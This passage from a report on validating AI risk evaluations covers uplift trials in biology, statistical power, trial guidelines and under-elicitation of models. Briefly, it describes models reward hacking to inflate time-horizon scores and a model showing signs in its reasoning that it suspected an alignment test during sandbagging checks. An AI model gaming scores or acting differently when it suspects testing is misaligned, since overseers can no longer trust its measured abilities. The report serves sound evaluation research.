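Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that AI helped somewhat with individual steps, but the pooled analysis was chosen after the trial and is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

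The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA assembly, which limits what we can conclude about a real attempt. It also covered only one route to harm. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied. We can therefore learn little from the trial about whether AI would help a team of experts design something new. The models tested are also several generations old, so the result is better evidence about how to run such a trial than about what today's models can do.

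*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The tasks, participants and time allowed all differed from the laboratory trial, so the difference between computer tasks and bench work may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer that took the fourfold figure as an estimate of how much AI helps in the laboratory would be making the kind of leap that Batalis warns about.

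### How many people a trial needs

A trial designer would want to know, before anyone recruits a participant, how small an effect the trial could detect. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and the developer wants to know whether the chatbot raises this to 35%. A common choice is 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

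$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 20% and 35% this gives about 135 people per group. The number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 20% | 35% | about 135 |
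| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |

A trial with 75 people per group, close to the size of the laboratory trial, has 80% power only if the chatbot raises the success rate from 20% to about 40% or more. If the chatbot raised it to 35%, the trial would miss the effect almost half the time.

Hong and colleagues did this kind of calculation. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They planned for 90% power with a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, so they needed about 75 people per group. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and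 colleagues give its forecasts as 12% and 27%, both lower than the rates they had assumed. With the forecast rates, the same plan would have needed about 115 people per group.

Both sets of numbers turned out too high, and the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). Knowledge of biology did not prevent this. The experts consulted had suggested that the protocols would be easier for novices than they were, while growing cells, which was supposed to depend on hands-on teaching, proved easier than expected. A larger pilot might have caught both errors. Using the number of steps each participant completed as the main outcome would also have helped, because it would have included information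 from the roughly 94% who didn't finish.

This trial's finding of "no significant difference" therefore leaves open a large effect in either direction. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is consistent with the AI making novices much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend an equivalence test for results like this. The team decides in advance how large an increase would be worrying, and claims safety only if the data rule out an increase that large. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. The laboratory trial rules that out for its own tasks and models, but not a doubling. A biosecurity specialist has to help choose between those limits, and the trial designer can then work out how many participants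 each would require. For instance, ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points from a 20% baseline requires about 200 people per group if the chatbot really makes no difference.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, argues that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour rather than for statistical power. Its reasoning is that hypothesis testing makes little sense when nobody currently uses these studies for a simple yes-or-no decision. That is a good argument for recording chat logs and watching people work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, such records helped show that AI users struggled with DNA assembly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. The argument is less convincing when a developer wants to say that its chatbot gives novices no meaningful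 help, because that is a yes-or-no claim and a study of ten participants cannot support it, however detailed the description.

### Guidelines for trials and reports

One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) called randomised trials of people using AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) tries to set a standard with 33 guidelines, drawn largely from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The guidelines rest on five principles. Four are kinds of validity: construct, internal (here, that the AI caused the difference), external, and statistical (that the statistics support the conclusion). The fifth is transparency, so that others can check and repeat the work.

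Many of the guidelines address problems that are unusual in a drug trial. People in the control group can open a chatbot on their phones, so researchers should track which tools all participants use. The two groups' interfaces should be identical apart from the AI, because otherwise a better layout might explain the result. Human graders should not know who had AI help, and the guidelines suggest a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as 0.70.

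The guidelines also provide a template for a well-scoped claim. For the laboratory trial, the claim would be roughly that, among people with little laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 AI models changed the rate of completing three core tasks by a factor of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. Any wider claim needs more evidence, and a developer that can't state its safety claim in this form has probably claimed too much.

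One recommendation suits safety work less well. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. In the example above, the stricter threshold raises the number of people needed per group from 135 to about 230. A team that adopted it but still recruited 135 per group would have only a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

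Vaccaro and colleagues instead prioritize catching dangerous models, since missing one is worse than a false alarm. They keep the 5% significance threshold and ask for 95% power, which requires about 225 people per group. This is the better choice for testing whether a model adds to a danger. A strict threshold makes more sense in an equivalence test, where a false positive means wrongly declaring a model safe. A statistician would see that the threshold limits a different error in each design, but a team copying a rule from a checklist might not.

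A further weakness, stated in the guidelines themselves, is that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Most of their component ideas have been used for decades in other fields, so the lack of testing is a reason to pilot the guidelines rather than ignore them.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that developers should measure harmful uplift as routinely as they now report benchmark scores. They define it as the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what existing tools provide. Their design tests people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition is easy to overlook, but without it a team could mistake novices' poor use of a model for a limit of the model. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

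The evidence they collected supports their complaint about current practice. Of nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, four gave no sample size. Their preferred measure, performance with AI divided by performance without it, depends heavily on the baseline. If 25% of people succeed unaided, even a model that made everyone succeed would score only 4, below the fivefold level in their example. Reporting both success rates alongside the ratio, which they also recommend, largely solves this problem.

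Readers can judge any of this only if developers publish what they did. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its six groups of questions cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

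To make any lack of validation visible, developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how much time they allowed for interpreting results before release, how well the graders agreed, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

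McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could disclose that its graders barely agreed and still meet the criterion on agreement. The standard is therefore most useful to a measurement specialist, who can assess what the report discloses. It applies to benchmarks but not to uplift studies, although an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

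### Tests of AI agents

Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, have more parts to validate. A model may write the tasks, another may play the user, and a third may grade the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the losses multiply:

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

Here $V_1$ is the validity of the tasks, $V_2$ the validity of the simulated users, and $V_3$ the validity of the grading. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal respectively, the whole test keeps at most 42%.

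Caban cites evidence of problems at the first two stages. A review of ten popular agent benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Another study compared simulated customers with real ones and found that an agent's success rate could shift by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones.

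Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of problem, so this proportion can't be used to estimate how common the omission is across the field. Some papers also don't need such a measure, because a program that applies a fixed rule has no second grader to compare with. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 when a score decides whether to release a system. The clinicians who tested VERA-MH had an agreement of 0.77, which is high enough for scoring a chatbot's risk but too low for deciding whether to release it.

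The formula is best taken as a warning. Validity can't be read off as a percentage, Caban calls the model a heuristic and not a theorem, and there was too little evidence to estimate the grading term for any of the paper's five benchmark setups. Even without the formula, perfect agreement among graders will not fix a test that an agent can pass by doing nothing. A team that has put all its effort into calibrating an AI grader may instead need a psychometrician to examine the tasks and the simulated users.

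### Can validation keep up with new models?

Developers can reasonably object that a model will be out of date before anyone has finished validating the test. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. One of its senior authors, writing for METR, reports that four leading models came out while the trial was running and that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

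Models can also change during a study. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the result reflects a changing set of tools. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Their interviewees want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. That would prevent changes during a trial, but the model would still be old by the end.

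The best reply is to validate the method and then reuse it. The METR post proposes a trial about every six months to check whether quick benchmark tests predict real help to novices. Between trials, developers would keep running those benchmarks on every model. If novices do better in the laboratory with higher-scoring models, a new model's score is evidence of how much that model would help novices, even if nobody has tested it with people. The laboratory trial also established how often novices succeed with the internet alone, which experts had disagreed about, and later studies can plan around that figure.

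The post acknowledges that this plan fails if a developer can't tighten a model's safeguards when the next trial brings bad news, or if the possible harm between two trials is intolerable. A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download can't tighten its safeguards, so it needs the evidence before release.

Vaccaro and colleagues go further and suggest predicting a new model's uplift with a regression on its benchmark scores, keeping human trials for spot checks and for cases where the prediction crosses a threshold. This is a sensible long-term aim, but there is far too little data for it now. Their table contains nine uplift ratios from five evaluations with different tasks, and several of those evaluations gave no sample size. A regression with a handful of benchmarks could fit nine points almost perfectly and still predict the next model's uplift badly. Benchmarks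 that every new model gets almost entirely right wouldn't help, because scores that no longer vary can't predict differences in uplift.

Validation therefore has to be repeated, though not for every model. A statistician can help decide in advance when to repeat it. The old evidence probably still applies to a new version of the same chatbot if its scores fall in the range that the last trial covered. A new trial is probably needed for a chatbot that watches a novice's hands through a camera and corrects mistakes, even if its benchmark score is unchanged, because the help reaches the novice in a different way. A claim about a different kind of user, such as trained biologists, probably needs a new trial too.

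Until the next trial, a developer can still act on an unvalidated test, as long as it uses the result mainly as a reason for caution. A high score on virology questions is enough to justify stronger safeguards. These take months to build, and the METR post advises developers to start before a trial shows that they are needed. But a low score on an unvalidated test is weak evidence of safety, so a developer should bring in a measurement specialist before telling the public that a model is safe.

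## How specialist-led tests can understate what a model can do

A model can score too low even when the questions, answer key and graders are sound, because the team may have run the model badly. This is called under-elicitation, and it is a risk when specialists lead a test. A virologist or psychiatrist may know exactly what to ask but have little experience getting a model to perform at its best. A developer that trusts the low score may then release the model with too few safeguards.

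### How the losses arise

Suppose a virologist wants to test how well a chatbot can explain why cell cultures die. The virologist writes 100 good questions and pastes them one at a time into a free account. That account may run an older or cheaper model than the one the safety claim is about. Reasoning may be switched off, although the model does better when it works through a problem first. The model may also have no tools for searching the literature or doing calculations.

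Asking a model each question only once can greatly understate its ability. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Repeated attempts matter a great deal in hacking, because the attacker can see at once which one worked. They matter less when a novice asks the model why a cell culture died, because finding the right explanation among ten might take weeks at the bench.

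A low cap on how much text the model may read and write during a task cuts off long tasks before the model finishes them. Refusals can also look like inability. If the chatbot refuses 30 of the 100 questions and gets 56 of the other 70 right, it scores 56% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they are excluded. The 80% is closer to what the model knows, though it may be too high if the model refused the hardest questions.

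Small losses also compound. If each of nine settings preserves a fraction $G_k$ of the model's performance, and the effects are independent, the whole test preserves

$$G_{\text{total}} = G_1 \times G_2 \times \cdots \times G_9$$

If nine test settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance, together they leave 63% of it, and at 90% each they leave 39%. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with a benchmark of software problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. It calculates that nine downgrades would reduce the score to 9.9%, about an eighth of the original. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those also involved switching to an older model. The example therefore shows how losses could compound, but it is poor evidence of how large they usually are.

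In practice, the settings used to test a model affect one another. Extra attempts can partly make up for missing reasoning. A larger budget may do little for a model that has no tools for trying things out, so a team that raises only the budget could see no gain and wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit.

Whether a test's settings are a mistake depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If a developer claims that its free chatbot responds well to people in distress, a free account with default settings is the right thing to test. Results from that account are weak evidence that the developer's best model cannot help a determined attacker.

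### How far published tests trail the best models

Gringras and Salahshoor have the most extensive evidence on how academics test language models. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 met their criteria, which included testing at least one named model on an applied task and reporting a numerical result. A language model sorted the records, and two people coded a sample by hand as a check.

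One study compared the most capable model tested in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so researchers were moving to better models, but too slowly to keep up.

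The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if they assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if they assume a full year. Among the 746 scorable papers that state a test date, the gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, since test dates are reported far more often in some fields than in others.

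Many papers also identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treats as the old GPT-3.5. The median gap would fall to 2.21 points if all of these papers had used the best model then available in ChatGPT, but many did not. Gringras and Salahshoor found 75 of these papers that ran their tests after GPT-4o's release and named the exact model in the full text, and 46 of those used an older model.

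The evidence on reporting depends less on assumptions. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of about a quarter of the papers. The table shows the share that reported each setting, counting only papers to which the setting applied.

| Setting | Share of full-text papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| How the authors prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
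| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All the model settings that applied | 1.2% |

Many people read just the abstract of a paper. Only 2.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode reported in the abstract whether it was on, and an estimated 52.5% of all the abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general instead of the particular model tested. A policy adviser who reads that "AI" cannot do something often has no way of knowing that the result came from a cheap model with no tools.

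Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a paper's conclusion is not necessarily wrong because it tested a model behind the frontier. They did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say whether a better model would have changed a paper's conclusion. One of their results is a reason not to assume that it would. If weak models explained many reports of AI failing, papers with negative conclusions should have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but there was no significant difference. The study also did not test why authors chose their models, though cost, access and slow publication are plausible reasons.

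The study also did not compare specialist authors with machine learning authors. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to account for authors' type of affiliation in one analysis but left it out. The closest substitute is a comparison between fields, which had mixed results. Education papers had the largest median gap (12.63 points) and papers on scientific reasoning the smallest (3.09). But 5% of coding papers gave a test date, compared with 28% of medical papers, and only 2.4% of coding papers reported every applicable setting. The study therefore supports the worry about specialist-led tests but does not prove it.

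Most of these papers are also not safety evaluations. When a developer hires a virologist to test its new model, the virologist will not use an old one by accident, so the lag matters less, but the other settings matter just as much.

### Harness, budget and the opposite error

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that set-up matters most for agents, which work through many steps. A harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed actions may let it finish tasks it never completes in a simpler harness. In OpenAI's tests on simulated computer networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier steps so that it could keep track of them during long runs.

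The token budget can have a similarly large effect. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. Raising the limit takes no special skill, but someone has to know that it affects the result.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000. AISI also recommends calculating the cost per success. A model that succeeds on 5% of $10 runs costs about $200 per success, which many criminals could afford. Reporting only the 5% success rate could make the risk look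 negligible.

Small token budgets understate a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A security specialist who kept the smaller budget would have missed most of that ability.

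A larger computing budget does not improve a model's results on every task. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. According to AISI, extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. A psychiatrist reviewing a chatbot's replies to people in distress would therefore probably miss little by using an ordinary budget. It is less clear whether this holds for a virologist, because larger budgets raised scores on the difficult academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

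Trying to draw out a model's full ability can also lead evaluators to overstate it. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. When people reviewed the successful runs, they found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A specialist can help catch such shortcuts. For example, a program may accept a correct diagnosis of a dead cell culture, while a virologist who reads the transcript notices that the model never examined the evidence and took the answer from a file left in the test environment.

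OpenAI distinguishes between finding out how much a model can do and comparing models fairly. Finding out how much a model can do calls for the strongest realistic harness, while a fair comparison calls for the same tasks, budget and scoring for every model, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them. A model can score much lower in a fair comparison than it would with a harness built for the task, so a developer that quotes that score as the limit of its model's ability is misusing it.

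OpenAI also asks outside testers to run at least a baseline test of its models with Codex, its own coding agent. The request is reasonable, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in Codex, because anyone who wanted to misuse the models could use Codex too.

### When security specialists got the higher score

Coming from outside machine learning does not by itself cause under-elicitation. The best counterexample is *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta that dates from when models were far weaker than they are now. Some of the tests required language models to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an input spill into memory the program uses for something else. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and the Meta team concluded that such models, as they then stood, were unlikely to change cyberattack or defence.

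Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for security flaws at Google's Project Zero, thought the set-up made the task unrealistically hard. The model received a program's whole source file and had to give a single answer without writing out any reasoning, whereas human security researchers form a hypothesis, test it and try again. For Project Naptime, Glazunov and Brand therefore let models reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Models could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the system automatically checked whether each attempt had worked.

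They also reran Meta's original prompt, which lets readers separate the effect of extra attempts from that of the new set-up. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer overflow tests.

| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Project Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Twenty attempts with the original prompt reached only 0.20, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning, tools and feedback. Some of the fixes were simple. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 with Naptime after 20 attempts. Adding one sentence that told it to find and exploit a vulnerability raised this to 0.72.

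On a second set of tests, which involved crashing a program, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of these programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped from 0.76 to 0.55. Their knowledge of security helped them correct both a score that was too low and one that was too high.

The Project Zero researchers had been building tools for language models since mid-2023, so they were skilled at elicitation as well as security. The Meta team may also have had security specialists, which would be further evidence that the two skills are separate. Security research is unusually close to software engineering, so a psychiatrist or a lawyer is much less likely to be able to build something like Naptime alone.

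Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that tests can only establish a lower bound on a model's ability. Logically, they are right, because nobody can prove that a better set-up doesn't exist. But they accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. This gives a team a target, though a higher one than it first appears. Even if the claim is about novices, the team has to match the best harness a novice could download, which an expert may have built. If the developer publishes the model's weights, attackers can do nearly everything the evaluators can.

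### Lack of skill and lack of access

A skilled team can also get a misleadingly low score if the developer gives it too little to work with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time. They define three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning.
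- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and can train it further on their own data.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine and change the model's internal states and train it in any way they choose.

Limited access to a model can make evaluators miss a dangerous ability. Safeguards on the public version may block answers the model could otherwise give, and usage limits may leave a team with too few attempts for a reliable estimate. Without seeing the model's reasoning, evaluators may be unable to tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real limit. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, the model still answered correctly after learning that high scores could block its release. But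 according to OpenAI, its reasoning in 52% of those samples showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason for caution.

Too little time can also lead a test to understate what a model can do. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. In that time, a team usually can't build its own harness or rerun tests that failed. AISI and Apollo Research were among the evaluators of Sonnet 4.5, so even groups that specialise in testing models have faced this limit.

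The table separates what an engineer can fix from what only the developer can provide.

| Problem | What a skilled engineer can do | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Older or cheaper model | Choose the strongest public version | The new model before its release |
| No reasoning or tools | Switch on reasoning and build a harness | The model's reasoning, and details of the tools it will have |
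| Refusals | Count them separately from wrong answers | A version without training to refuse |
| Small budget | Raise the cap and help the model keep track of long tasks | Higher usage limits |
| Too little time | Reuse an existing harness | Several weeks of access |

To find out whether a team's score was low because of limited skill or limited access, a developer can change one at a time. If a more skilled team scores higher with the same access, the first team lacked skill. If the first team scores higher with more access, limited access was at least part of the problem. But deeper access only helps a team that can use it. A virologist working alone, for example, will gain nothing from seeing a model's internal states.

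### Checks that reveal under-elicitation

The EU's Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a developer has done this. The non-profit Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers reported about models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their elicitation methods. The institute found no mention of any from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though they may have done work they did not report.

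The most useful check is to read the failed runs. METR's March 2024 guidelines distinguish real failures, such as a mistake about a difficult technical concept, from spurious ones, such as refusals and software bugs. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 tasks. It refuses 12, a bug cuts off the instructions in nine, the harness crashes in five, and the model gives a wrong explanation in 14. The reported score is 60%, but it would be 86% if the model could have completed all 26 tasks that failed for spurious reasons. METR advises evaluators to fix the problems and rerun those tasks, or to count the tasks as successes.

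METR expects that an attentive person with no subject knowledge can recognise spurious failures caused by a model's habits, such as refusing or giving up early. But the virologist has to check the 14 explanations counted as wrong, and might find that two of them are defensible.

Several other checks take little time:

- Run an older model with a known score through the same set-up. If it does much worse than expected, the set-up is probably at fault.
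- Look at the easiest tasks. A capable model that fails many of them is probably having trouble with the instructions or the tools.
- Repeat some tasks. METR gives the example of scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, which could mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the harness sometimes crashes.
- Plot the score against the budget. If it is still rising at the cap, the team should report it as a lower bound.
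- Ask someone else to beat the score. METR suggests that the first team declare that it knows of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that a second team then try.

METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The check by a second team depends least on those guesses, because it directly tests whether someone else can get better performance from the model. Even one engineer working for two days could reveal a large problem, but failing to improve the score in that time would be only weak reassurance.

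The team should also publish its settings. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and treat three items as essential: the exact version of the model, whether the claim is about the best models or a particular kind, and whether reasoning was turned on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers. For agents, OpenAI would add the harness, the tools and the budget, including the number of attempts.

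### Pairing a specialist with an elicitation engineer

The most direct remedy is to pair the specialist with an elicitation engineer, someone whose job is to get the best performance out of the model. The specialist should help design the set-up as well as the questions. Naptime worked partly because its tools resembled the ones security researchers use. In the virus example, the virologist might point out that anyone diagnosing a dying cell culture would look at it under a microscope. The engineer could then give the model photographs of the culture and a tool for searching the literature.

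The engineer improves the prompts and harness on one set of questions, while the virologist keeps a separate set for the final score. They read the failures together, so the engineer can fix the software and the virologist can decide which explanations are really wrong. They also read a sample of the successes to look for shortcuts. Before they start, they should agree on how much time and money to spend on elicitation, so they aren't tempted to stop as soon as the score looks reassuringly low.

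The engineer may be needed for only part of the project. Whether the pairing is worthwhile depends on what the developer wants to claim. If no such engineer is available, the virologist can still report what the model did, but the developer should not treat the model's failures as evidence that it lacks the ability.

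## What outside specialists cost, and cheaper ways to use them

Besides paying a fee, a developer that adds a virologist to a team of engineers has to find the right person, agree a contract, explain how language models behave, guard any dangerous findings and allow time for all of this. Developers can avoid much of the expense and effort by using specialists only for the work that needs them.

### Fees, hours and recruitment

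Published evaluations rarely give pay rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or in credit for using its models, and that some decline it. It gives no amounts. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam announced $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages about $900 per winning question, but later audits still found errors in the answer key.

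Hours are easier to work out. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies each gave 2,880 scores. The laboratory trial of novices allowed for nearly 24,000 participant-hours at most.

Most grading jobs are much smaller. If two clinicians each grade 100 replies at six minutes per reply, the grading takes 20 hours. Each clinician also needs two hours of training and 90 minutes to discuss disagreements, which brings the total to 27 hours, or $5,400 at an assumed rate of $200 an hour. Having them both grade 5,000 replies would take 1,000 hours and cost $200,000. An AI grader can grade the 5,000 instead, once its error rate has been measured against the clinicians' grades.

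A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty about the AI grader's errors, and halving that uncertainty takes about four times as many replies. Here that means 400 replies and 80 hours of grading, or $16,000. This is still less than a tenth of the cost of having clinicians grade everything.

Finding the right specialist can be harder than paying the fee. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, thinks outside assessment can bring valuable expertise to the field. But it acknowledges that few experts both know a subject deeply and can draw out a model's full ability, and it wants dedicated training for them. A developer that can't find such a person can hire, for example, a virologist and an engineer to work together.

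The virologist still has to learn that a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, refuse a question it could answer, or change its answer when the question is slightly reworded. If an engineer runs the model and the virologist only reads the replies, an hour with some examples may be enough. A virologist who will question the model directly needs longer.

### Secrecy and security

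Specialists who test an unreleased model usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement. In the contract extracts that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. Assessors may use their work in non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Another extract makes an exception for academic results from publicly released versions.

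Terms that restrict publication are a bigger problem for an academic than for a consultant. A university virologist who spends three weeks on a test and cannot publish the results has little to show for the work when applying for a grant. The developer may have to pay more, or agree in advance which results the virologist can publish after the model is released.

Dangerous findings need stronger protection, because a list of the questions about a virus that a chatbot answered usefully could help an attacker. Before assessors receive sensitive information, the Forum expects them to show that they can protect it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit, and in May attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that nobody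 reached sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security afterwards.

An organisation like METR can spread that spending over many projects, but a virologist hired for a week cannot. It is usually cheaper for the developer to provide a secure laptop or a desk on its premises. The developer can also limit what the specialist sees, since someone checking an answer key doesn't need the model's most dangerous outputs.

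### Coordination and vocabulary

Each person added to a team has to keep in touch with others. If every pair in a group of $n$ people needs to talk, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A group of four people has 6 pairs, and a group of eight has 28. If each pair talks for half an hour a week, each person spends an hour and a half on these conversations in the group of four and three and a half hours in the group of eight. The group's total rises from 6 to 28 person-hours a week.

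Few teams need every pair to talk. If one member of an eight-person team coordinates with everyone else, the team needs only seven links. But the coordinator may misunderstand a clinician's objection and pass on the wrong one, so the clinician should still speak directly to the engineer who writes the scoring code.

Research on scientific teams suggests that working across organisations is a bigger obstacle than working across disciplines. Cummings and Kiesler (2005), in *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries*, studied 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with lead researchers at more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, such as new ideas and tools. Projects that spanned more disciplines reported about as many good outcomes as the rest. Bringing people together in person somewhat reduced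 the disadvantage of involving several universities.

Their larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (2007), covered 491 projects. Those with more universities again had fewer good outcomes, and they also did less to coordinate their work. In the statistical analysis, this difference in coordination explained the link between more universities and poorer outcomes.

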